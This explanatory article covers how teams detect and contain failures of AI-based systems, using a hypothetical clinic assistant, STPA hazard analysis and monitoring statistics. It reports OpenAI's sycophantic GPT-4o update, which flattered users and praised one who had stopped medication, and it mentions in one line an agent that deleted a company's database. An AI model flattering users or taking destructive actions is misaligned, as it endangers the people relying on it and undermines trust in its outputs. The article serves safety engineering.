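# How to respond when an AI-based system fails in production

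## What does it mean for an AI-based system to fail in production?

An AI-based system is a product or service in which an AI model does part of the work. The model is a program that has learned from data to produce text, predictions or decisions. The system is in production once people depend on it. A wrong answer that would have taken up some of the developers' time during development now reaches a patient, a customer or a pilot, and someone has to deal with it while other people are still using the system. Two organisations usually share the responsibility: the provider, which supplies the model, and the deployer, which runs the service built on it.

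A hypothetical clinic uses an AI assistant to answer 10,000 patient messages a day. Most are about appointments, prescriptions and test results, but ten are from patients who need urgent care. Reviewers grade 99% of the replies acceptable. Then the assistant begins to tell two of the ten urgent patients to wait. It answers everyone else as before, and no alarm goes off.

Engineers have long distinguished a failure from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the moment when the service that users receive departs from correct service. A fault is the cause that investigators establish or suspect. An error is the wrong internal state between the two, which may or may not reach a user. At the clinic, the failure is the reply that tells the patient to wait. The fault might be an outdated instruction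 in the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model along with the patient's message. Such an instruction could have no effect for months, until a patient words a message in a way that triggers it.

Deciding whether a system has failed can require judgment. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a service can meet its written specification and still fail, because the specification described the wrong thing. This is a complication with conventional software but close to the normal case with a language model, since nobody can write down in advance the correct reply to every message a patient might send.

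A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under conditions likely to occur. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard analysis method used in aviation and other industries, instead considers whether the state would lead to harm under worst-case conditions, and warns analysts not to list broken components as hazards. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the cloud away from people. The clinic's hazard is that an urgent patient is waiting and no clinician knows. A bad reply can cause this, but so can a good reply if its alert never reaches the nurses. The harm is what then happens to the patient, such as treatment that comes too late.

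An incident is a failure that caused harm or required a response, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. If a patient ignores the assistant's advice, goes to hospital and is fine, the clinic has had a near miss. Official definitions differ from these. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", a term that covers both events and states. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions. If an outage harms nobody but three engineers have to get up at night to fix it, the clinic's technical staff would call it an incident, but the OECD would not. Reporting schemes also differ on this point, and *Designing Incident Reporting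 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions of their design. Because of these differences, counts of "AI incidents" from different sources are rarely comparable.

### The model and the system around it

The system is the model together with its prompts, data, tools, software, staff and procedures. A fault in any of the other parts can make the system fail even when the model works as designed.

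In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and other extremist content on the social network X. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) puts the duration at 16 hours. xAI blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It said an outdated line had led Grok to mirror the tone of surrounding posts, including extremist ones (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). That explanation is convenient for xAI, and a different model might have resisted the same instruction, so prompt faults and model faults are harder to separate than the apology suggested.

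A faulty router is a clearer case of failure. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an "autoswitcher", which sends each request to one of several models. It broke for part of a day, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", chief executive Sam Altman said in remarks quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The models had not changed, but users were getting the wrong one.

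*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how a personal assistant that Wu ran reported a crisis that never happened. A logging bug saved a web server's error page into a cache (a store of saved data) that was supposed to hold news for the next step. The language model processed the error text and wrote a confident industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models), which the assistant delivered as a routine digest. Wu documented four fabrications of this sort and found that in each, the surrounding software had supplied polluted text and the model had continued fluently from it, as its training prepared it to do.

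Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. The same mistake by the same model could lead a clinic assistant to misreport an appointment if it can only read the calendar, or to cancel the appointment if it can also edit the calendar.

Many production failures in AI-based systems start outside the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorted 150 production incidents by where each began. Only 31 began in generation, the step in which the model writes its output, and some of those stemmed from bad retrieval. Another 38 began in retrieval, which finds documents for the model to work from, 29 in external tools, 28 in the software that sequences the steps, and 24 in the connections between components. The sample favours this result, because it included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, and 97 of the reports came from open-source projects.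 However, a study with a different sample, *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), found a similar pattern. It examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main reliability problems to environment, configuration and deployment. Neither study gives a base rate for the industry, but together they are a good reason to doubt any diagnosis that considers only the model.

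### Four kinds of failure

For users, the most obvious failure is that the service is unavailable. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. In 115 of them, requests returned a generic server error code, and in another 16 they timed out. Patients would see an error message and might phone the clinic instead.

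Sometimes the service keeps running but its quality falls. Paul and Nandy describe a company's system that used an embedding model, a program that turns text into numbers so that software can match a question to similar passages. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, yet the system still fetched its usual number of documents and wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. Nine days passed before a user's complaint prompted an investigation.

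A plausible but harmful output can do damage in a single reply without changing average quality. The clinic's advice to wait is an example, because it is polite and well written but dangerous. Wu's assistant produced a real case when it invented repair instructions for the operating system of the computer it ran on.

The remaining kind of failure is a harmful action. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. A wrong choice can therefore take effect before anyone has read it, as when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. A person may ignore bad advice, but a database executes the commands it receives.

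Falling quality and plausible harmful outputs are often silent failures, in which the system keeps running and its outputs look normal. Paul and Nandy put 51% of their incidents in this group. In older engineering literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call the modern sense "unsignaled failure". One kind of failure can also turn into another. The invented Hugging Face crisis began as a failed web request, which is an obvious, ordinary failure, and reached the user as a well-written but false account.

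### What ordinary repair habits miss

A programmer who gets a bug report normally reproduces the bug, finds the cause, changes the code and runs the same input again to confirm the fix. Each of those steps is less reliable when a language model is involved.

Failures can be hard to reproduce because the same input can give different outputs. A language model typically picks each next fragment of text at random from a set of weighted options, so two runs can diverge after a few words. Wu's system included a parser that required the model's answer to follow a fixed pattern of lines. The model usually followed the pattern but occasionally left out a line, which causes a parser that counts lines to read the wrong ones. At the clinic, suppose that every urgent message has the same one-in-five chance of getting the bad reply. An engineer who replays one of them five times will see five good replies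 about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33) and may well close the case. It takes fourteen good replies in a row for the probability of such a run, with the fault still present, to drop below 5%. If the failure instead depends on the patient's wording, replaying a message that lacks that wording may never reproduce it.

Failures often have several causes, so looking for a single one can also mislead. In reports on 22 incidents, Wu found that nearly all had a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. In the case of the invented crisis, the refused web request was harmless until a logging bug put its text where the model would read it, and the result stayed hidden because no check compared the digest with its sources. Repairing only the web request would leave the other two weaknesses in place for the next trigger. These incidents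 all come from one assistant with one owner, who also classified them, and larger organisations may have different weaknesses. But failures with several causes also occur in larger systems. At Anthropic, an AI company, overlapping product changes in spring 2026 looked to users like one broad decline.

Failures can also do damage quickly, because software repeats a mistake without the fatigue or suspicion that might make a person stop. Paul and Nandy describe a system that retried all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges after a tool returned a malformed response. Its retry logic did not increase the delay between attempts or list malformed responses among the errors that should end retries. In eight of the ten timeout incidents they studied, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

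The clinic's assistant handles about seven messages a minute. A fault in a shared prompt affects every conversation from the moment it goes live, whereas a receptionist who misunderstands a rule affects the callers on one shift, and a colleague at the next desk may notice. If a failure misdirected two urgent patients a day and lasted nine days, as the indexing fault did, it would affect 18 people, none of whom would know about the others. Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious AI incident includes a "series of events", so smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. Because the total grows while the failure continues, the team's first job is to limit the failure, even if it doesn't yet understand it.

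### Stopping safely, or carrying on

Limiting a failure requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm while people deal with the fault. For many machines, the safe state is standing still. For example, a lift's cable holds the brakes open, so if the cable snaps, the brakes grip the rails and the cabin stops.

The lift is fail-safe. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent, and they call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of normal service. A fail-safe system can therefore still fail and cause some harm, as when passengers survive but are stuck between floors for an hour.

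An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its critical systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep providing the essential function after a fault. One common design runs three identical units and compares their outputs. If one disagrees, the other two carry on. A fail-operational system may also drop to a degraded mode, such as a limited or emergency service, as long as it still provides the essential function. Fail-operational systems cost more than systems that simply stop after a fault. They also depend on detecting the fault correctly, because a system that keeps running under the control of a faulty unit is worse than one that stopped.

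Most AI-based products, like the lift, seem safe to switch off. A writing assistant can go offline for an afternoon and its users will manage. Switching off the clinic's assistant stops it from giving bad advice, but patients will keep writing to it. If nobody reads their messages or tells them so, ten urgent patients a day will be waiting without a clinician's knowledge, whereas the original failure affected two. Switching the assistant off is therefore safe for the clinic only when urgent patients have another way to reach someone who can help them.

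## How does safety engineering differ from reviewing the quality of outputs?

The clinic's figure of 99% acceptable replies comes from output quality review, in which people, tests or other models grade what a system produces. In safety engineering, engineers first identify the losses that nobody involved would accept. They then design the whole system, including the role of its staff, so that a wrong output does not lead to one of those losses. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A team that relies on grades alone may first learn of a dangerous failure from the people it hurt.

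### What an average hides

To review quality before a release, the clinic's engineers could run the assistant on a test set, a fixed collection of patient messages with reference answers or marking criteria. After release, nurses can grade a sample of its replies. Their time is expensive, so a second language model may act as a judge and grade thousands of replies against written criteria, though it can miss the same errors as the model it grades. The clinic can also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of patients and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's.

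These methods are good for comparing versions and detecting a broad decline in quality. For example, even a small graded sample would probably have revealed the indexing fault that Paul and Nandy described.

The clinic's failure would not show up in the average quality score. On a normal day, 9,900 of the 10,000 replies are acceptable. When two urgent patients get the wrong advice, the score drops from 99.00% to 98.98%. Even if reviewers graded every reply, the daily count of bad replies would vary by about ten through chance alone, and grading only a sample makes the change harder to see. The average also gives a reply with the wrong opening hours the same weight as one that tells a patient with chest pain to wait.

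If the assistant had previously handled all ten urgent messages correctly, a separate score for them would fall from 100% to 80%, which would be easy to notice. But someone first has to decide to score urgent messages separately, and then find them without relying on the assistant, because its sorting may be what failed.

Grading replies also misses failures elsewhere in the system. If the assistant correctly tells a patient that a nurse will phone within ten minutes, but the alert to the nurse gets lost, a reviewer would still mark the reply as excellent. The patient may be in more danger than one who got bad advice, because she has a reason to wait for the call instead of going to hospital.

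### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on software and safety, has long argued against treating reliability as a measure of safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe if its requirements leave out something that safety depends on.

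Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, as engineers who knew the legs would have expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as specified. According to the *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, the software may not have been meant to run at that point, but engineers had started it early to even out the processor's load.

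The reverse case is a system that often departs from its requirements without hurting anyone. Leveson gives the example of operators who prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that would cause one in the circumstances. They are unreliable by definition, because they didn't follow the procedure. Similarly, a version of the clinic assistant might get 5% of its replies wrong, mostly by muddling appointment times, but pass every message about a worrying symptom to a nurse. It would lose an A/B test against the version that scores 99% and misses two urgent patients a day, but it would be safer as long as the nurses could keep up with the false alarms.

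Improving reliability sometimes makes accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, so the rupture can do more damage.

In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson goes further and says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She argues that testing can show only that software meets its requirements, so it cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong. She bases this on the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, largely involving conventional software, which programmers write to a specification. A language model can break a requirement that everyone understood and wrote down correctly. The clinic, for example, never asked for urgent patients to wait. Her claim therefore applies only partly to language models, but it does apply to reviewers' marking criteria. If the criteria reward politeness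 and brevity, a high score shows only that the replies are polite and brief.

### STPA, applied to the clinic

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

Analysts start by naming the losses. For the clinic, these would include the death or avoidable injury of a patient and the release of private medical information to the wrong person. They then derive hazards from each loss. The main hazard for the first loss is the one from the previous section, an urgent patient waiting without a clinician's knowledge. The *STPA Handbook* recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. It also rules out the word "unsafe" in describing them, because "the assistant gives unsafe advice" doesn't specify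 what makes the advice unsafe, which the analysis is supposed to determine.

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For the clinic, one constraint might be that a clinician must know about every urgent patient within five minutes. If an urgent patient has waited longer than that, a second constraint requires the clinic to find out and contact the patient. Neither constraint mentions the AI model. The handbook advises analysts not to specify a particular solution in a constraint this early, because they might overlook a better one.

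Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with orders running down and information running back up. The clinic's manager sets the assistant's instructions and the nurses' shifts, the nurses can overrule the assistant, and the assistant replies to patients. Patients send messages to the assistant, the assistant sends alerts to the nurses, and the manager receives a monthly quality score. The diagram already shows a flaw, which is that the nurses learn about urgent patients only through the assistant. If it files an urgent message as routine, the nurses have no way of knowing that the patient needs help, even though they have the authority to provide it.

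The analysts then go through every order in the diagram, which STPA calls a control action, and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The handbook gives four ways in which this can happen. For two of the assistant's control actions, the results might look like this:

| How the action goes wrong | Telling a patient to wait | Alerting a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | Patients with minor complaints crowd the urgent appointments | An urgent patient writes and no nurse hears of it |
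| It happens when it should not | An urgent patient stays at home | Alerts about routine messages bury the urgent ones |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The reply arrives before the patient has described every symptom | The alert arrives after the last nurse has gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The advice still stands after the symptoms get worse | The alert leaves the screen before anyone has read it |

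Each entry needs its context, because telling a patient to wait is the right answer to most messages. A safeguard, such as an emergency phone line, is not a reason to remove an entry, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the safeguard fails too. Safeguards can also cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products built on machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

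The analysts then ask why each unsafe action might occur. In her column, Leveson says the most common cause is that whoever is in control has a wrong picture of the situation, like a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft has stalled. At the clinic, the assistant might classify a message as routine because the patient wrote "a bit of tightness" instead of "chest pain". A better model would help with that problem, but it would not help if a nurse saw an empty alert queue and concluded that nobody was waiting, when in fact the alert service had crashed.

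The last step is to write constraints for each part of the system. One might be that any message containing a term from a list of symptoms also goes to a nurse, whatever the assistant replies. Another might be that nurses must be able to tell an empty queue from a broken one. To meet it, the clinic could send a test alert every ten minutes and show a warning on the screen if the alert doesn't arrive. Some constraints will need a fallback, such as sending all messages to staff when the assistant cannot be trusted. The symptom list will miss some wordings, so the clinic still needs a way to find patients who have waited too long. But with these measures, nurses could phone both patients within minutes even if the assistant still got two urgent replies a day wrong and scored 98.98%.

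### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in the company's tests, and began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an unusually detailed account of the cause and the decision to launch.

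GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each update was trained partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

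OpenAI then put the update through its usual review. The offline evaluations, which are test sets run before release, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. Employees called the winning candidate HH. People liked HH's answers better and had a higher chance of returning each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

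Some of the people who tested the model by hand told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, although the review would then have missed some of the best evidence available. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and launched the model.

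The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. Complaints started at once. Some replies were silly, such as one telling a user that their idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Others were dangerous. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT's reply began, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

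Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. The change took effect far sooner than replacing the model could. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two versions. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause.

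On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback to a version of the model from late March, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid introducing new problems. The March version was also too sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

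In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

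Better quality review could have caught the flattery. It was a broad change in the model's typical behaviour, which test sets measure well, and OpenAI already had a written rule to grade against. Its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers. On this point, the episode shows that OpenAI's review was incomplete, but gives little reason to doubt quality review itself.

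More A/B testing would not have revealed the danger to users in crisis and would only have strengthened the case for launching. A user who is delighted to hear that giving up medication was brave may well click the thumbs-up button, and an A/B test counts that click as a success. To find this danger, someone at OpenAI would have had to start from the loss, a user who comes to harm after acting on the chatbot's encouragement, and then look for conversations that could lead there. OpenAI did test the model's answers about suicide and health, but the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress.

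An STPA diagram of the launch decision would also have shown that the testers had the relevant information but could not stop the release, while the people who could stop it were looking at favourable numbers. The *STPA Handbook* lists feedback that goes to someone with no power to act on it among the flaws such a diagram can reveal. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users had been foreseen. Years earlier, she had tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

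### Is safety a property of the model?

If the danger depends so much on who uses a system and what surrounds it, testing the model alone may not establish much about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes this argument with the example of phishing emails. Such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask someone to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so the better defences are outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

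The clinic fits this argument well in one respect. "Wait until Monday" is good advice for a mild rash and terrible advice for chest pain, so nobody can grade it without the patient's message. But the essay is mainly about misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents. It also says that studying models makes sense when the harm comes from people relying on flawed medical advice, which is the clinic's problem.

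Model behaviour clearly matters there, since a new model that misjudged one urgent message in ten, rather than two, would halve the number of dangerous replies. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The GPT-4o episode supports his view, because the app and its users were the same before and after the update, and OpenAI's main remedy was to replace the model. Whether the flattery hurt anyone still depended on the user, since praising a plan for a cereal café is far less dangerous than praising a decision to stop medication, which can be fatal.

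Leveson makes the claim more carefully in her column. She writes that a component's behaviour can contribute to a hazard, but that engineers cannot determine how much without considering the rest of the system. The clinic can measure how often its model gives urgent patients bad advice, but it cannot tell from that figure alone how many of them will wait unnoticed, because that also depends on the alerts, the symptom list and the nurses.

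A more serious difficulty is that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose assistant might do. The clinic's assistant has a narrow job, whereas people bring ChatGPT their homework, code and personal problems. STPA reduces this difficulty because analysts list dangerous states rather than every route to them. For example, the state "a user is acting on a plan that endangers someone and that the assistant encouraged" would cover cases involving medication, violence and much else.

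The problem returns when analysts try to enforce the constraint. Software can check whether a message about chest pain reached a nurse. It cannot check in the same way that an assistant never encourages a dangerous plan, so a person or another model has to judge each conversation, and either can make mistakes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) accepts that precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents and limits its method to agents with a specific task. A company can use a hazard analysis of a general assistant to decide what to test and watch for, but the analysis offers much weaker guarantees. OpenAI concluded from its own failure that evaluations will miss some problems, which appear only in use. Fast detection and a working rollback are therefore part of the safety design.

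### Recent uses of STPA on AI, and their limits

Doshi and colleagues show how far the method can go on a narrow task, using the example of an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. Nobody has attacked the system, and each tool has worked as intended.

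One proposal adapts STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an AI agent that reschedules meetings and sends notification emails. The analysis starts with something people value, such as privacy, and identifies the loss to prevent, which is a leak of private information. This leads to a requirement that the emails contain only essential details, and then to a rule that software can enforce: no data that is private to the user may flow into an email to someone else. A separate program outside the agent would check every tool call before it runs, so the rule would not depend on the model to follow it. A test of the idea used Alloy, a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. However, the test covered only a formal model. The program that would enforce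 the rules on real agents was still only planned, and any such guarantee depends on correct labels for what is private.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA to study doctors working with diagnostic AI, which is the application closest to the clinic. The hazards they identify include a clinician relying too heavily on the system and a clinician dismissing it too readily. The constraint for the first hazard, that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, does little until something in the design enforces it. They propose a screen that shows several explanations of the AI's diagnosis and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Their analysis deliberately excludes poor data and failures of the algorithm, so an analysis with the same limits at the clinic would miss a fault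 in the assistant itself.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked at a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. One unsafe control action they identified is a shutdown order that comes too late because a warning sat in a queue or approval took too long. Testing the model would not reveal this delay. With a related method, they also found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody with matching authority to cut it back. They worked from public documents, so such a person may exist inside the companies. They lacked operational data, so they could not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and they chose not to rank them.

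They also acknowledge that different analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards from the same sources. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied STPA separately to three parts of the development of an image generator, also warns that results can differ drastically with the scope the analysts choose. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study of image generators, notes that a company culture of fast launches can reduce the quality of an analysis, and that analyses are hard to validate because they predict failures that have not happened yet.

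The evidence on cost is mixed. The *STPA Handbook* says that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost, but this is the judgement of people who promote the method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main constraint on this kind of analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author spent 10–12 hours on each scope, not counting the interviews and workshops that supplied the information. That much work is manageable for a clinic with ten urgent patients a day but harder to sustain for a product that changes every week, since each change to the prompts, tools or staffing can invalidate part of the diagram. Learned systems also add work. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning, has to reinterpret STPA's steps because they no longer correspond clearly to parts that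 engineers designed.

Some researchers now use language models to speed up the analysis, but these tools can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool, including its validation checks and the on-call engineer. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft their loss scenarios, then reviewed them by hand. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they present their scenarios as candidates in a list that may be incomplete.

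## How does a team find out that its system is failing?

A hazard analysis gives the clinic a list of dangerous states, but someone still has to notice when the system enters one. Teams do this through monitoring, which means collecting data from the running system and checking whether it still behaves as expected. With AI-based systems, people often notice a failure before automated monitors detect it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. Customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, but only 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors caught the rest, and 11.0% of the generative AI incidents they raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

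This gap existed partly because the AI services and their monitoring were immature. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. But such tools mostly detect errors and delays, which a wrong answer from a language model usually doesn't cause.

### Error rates and drift

The easiest signal to collect is the error rate, the share of requests that fail or time out. One of the Microsoft monitors opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. The clinic's assistant answers about 417 messages an hour, so 17 failures in an hour would trigger the same rule. This rule would catch an outage quickly but would never catch the clinic's failure, because the software counts a reply that tells an urgent patient to wait as a success. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents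 that Chen and colleagues examined, the service returned a result without an error, but the result was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Lowering the threshold would not reveal these incidents and would raise more false alarms.

Teams therefore also watch for drift, a change in the data over time. Input drift means that incoming messages no longer resemble those from a reference period. In January, more patients write about fever and coughs, so the clinic's inputs drift even if the assistant answers every message well. If the clinic's failure comes from an outdated instruction in the prompt, a monitor for input drift won't detect it, because the patients' messages haven't changed.

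The assistant's outputs are more promising, since the number of messages it passes to nurses as urgent would fall from ten a day to eight. But if the number of urgent patients varies at random around an average of ten, the clinic will see eight or fewer on one day in three even when nothing is wrong. The clinic would have to count for about 18 days to reliably tell an average of eight from an average of ten, and about 36 patients would get the wrong advice in that time. It would need longer if some of the messages passed on as urgent were not urgent.

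Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and warn against treating drift as proof of failure. A team can observe a change in a model's predictions without knowing the right answers, but without those answers it cannot conclude that the predictions got worse. Concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, is a more dangerous kind. During a measles outbreak, for example, a rash that could have waited last month might need attention today. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, fewer than monitored any other property.

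Detecting it requires fresh correct answers, which often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive once a system is deployed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of these answers as a barrier to monitoring. At the clinic, the correct answer might be a hospital admission two days later. A daily list of patients who went to hospital soon after the assistant told them to wait would come too late for the people on it, but it could protect later patients.

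### Finding two messages among 10,000

The most direct check is for nurses to read the replies. Suppose they grade 200 a day, a random 2% of the total. If the system mishandles two urgent messages a day, the nurses will find one every 25 days on average, and by then about 50 will have occurred.

The nurses could also be unlucky. There is a 36% chance (0.98 to the 50th power) that they find none of the first 50 mishandled messages, and that chance falls below 5% only after 75 days, when 150 patients have been affected. The number of cases they find rises only in proportion to the number of replies they read, so they would have to read 5,000 replies a day to find one case a day on average.

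The clinic can find far more of the mishandled messages with a filter than with a random sample. It could use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to score every message for signs of urgency and send the high scorers to a nurse. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the filter selects, and precision is the share of selected messages that are urgent. With 90% recall, the filter selects nine of the ten urgent messages. With 5% precision, those nine are one-twentieth of the selection, so the nurses read 180 messages a day. They find an average of 1.8 of the 2 mishandled messages each day, 45 times as many as in a slightly larger random sample. The low precision only means that they also read 171 harmless messages a day. If they read the selection within minutes, they can also phone patients in time, so the filter can protect patients as well as measure failures.

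The figure of 1.8 assumes that the filter and the assistant make unrelated mistakes, but both may misread the same odd wording. Even if the filter recognised only one in ten of the mishandled messages, the nurses would find one about every five days instead of every 25.

The clinic will struggle to find out how good its filter is. Each day the filter rejects 9,820 messages, one of them urgent, so nurses who sampled 200 rejected messages a day would find an urgent one about once every seven weeks. It is still worth continuing to grade a small random sample, because this is the only one of these checks that does not depend on somebody's guess about where the failures are.

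A language model acting as a judge could grade all 10,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, which the nurses could manage. But there is little independent evidence about such tools. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where much of it is vendors' claims about their own products.

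### Tests with known answers

The clinic can also send messages from invented patients to its assistant. If a test patient reports chest pain, an alert should appear on a nurse's screen, so the test covers the whole route from message to nurse. Such coverage is rare. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the outputs. None of their sources monitored all five, and only eight monitored four.

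If the assistant has a one-in-five chance of mishandling each urgent message, a batch of 14 urgent test messages has a 96% chance of drawing at least one bad reply. Attendees at the NIST workshops considered how often to monitor an open question, but the clinic can work out an answer from its own numbers. A patient gets bad advice every 12 hours on average, so hourly batches would usually reveal the failure before it affected anyone.

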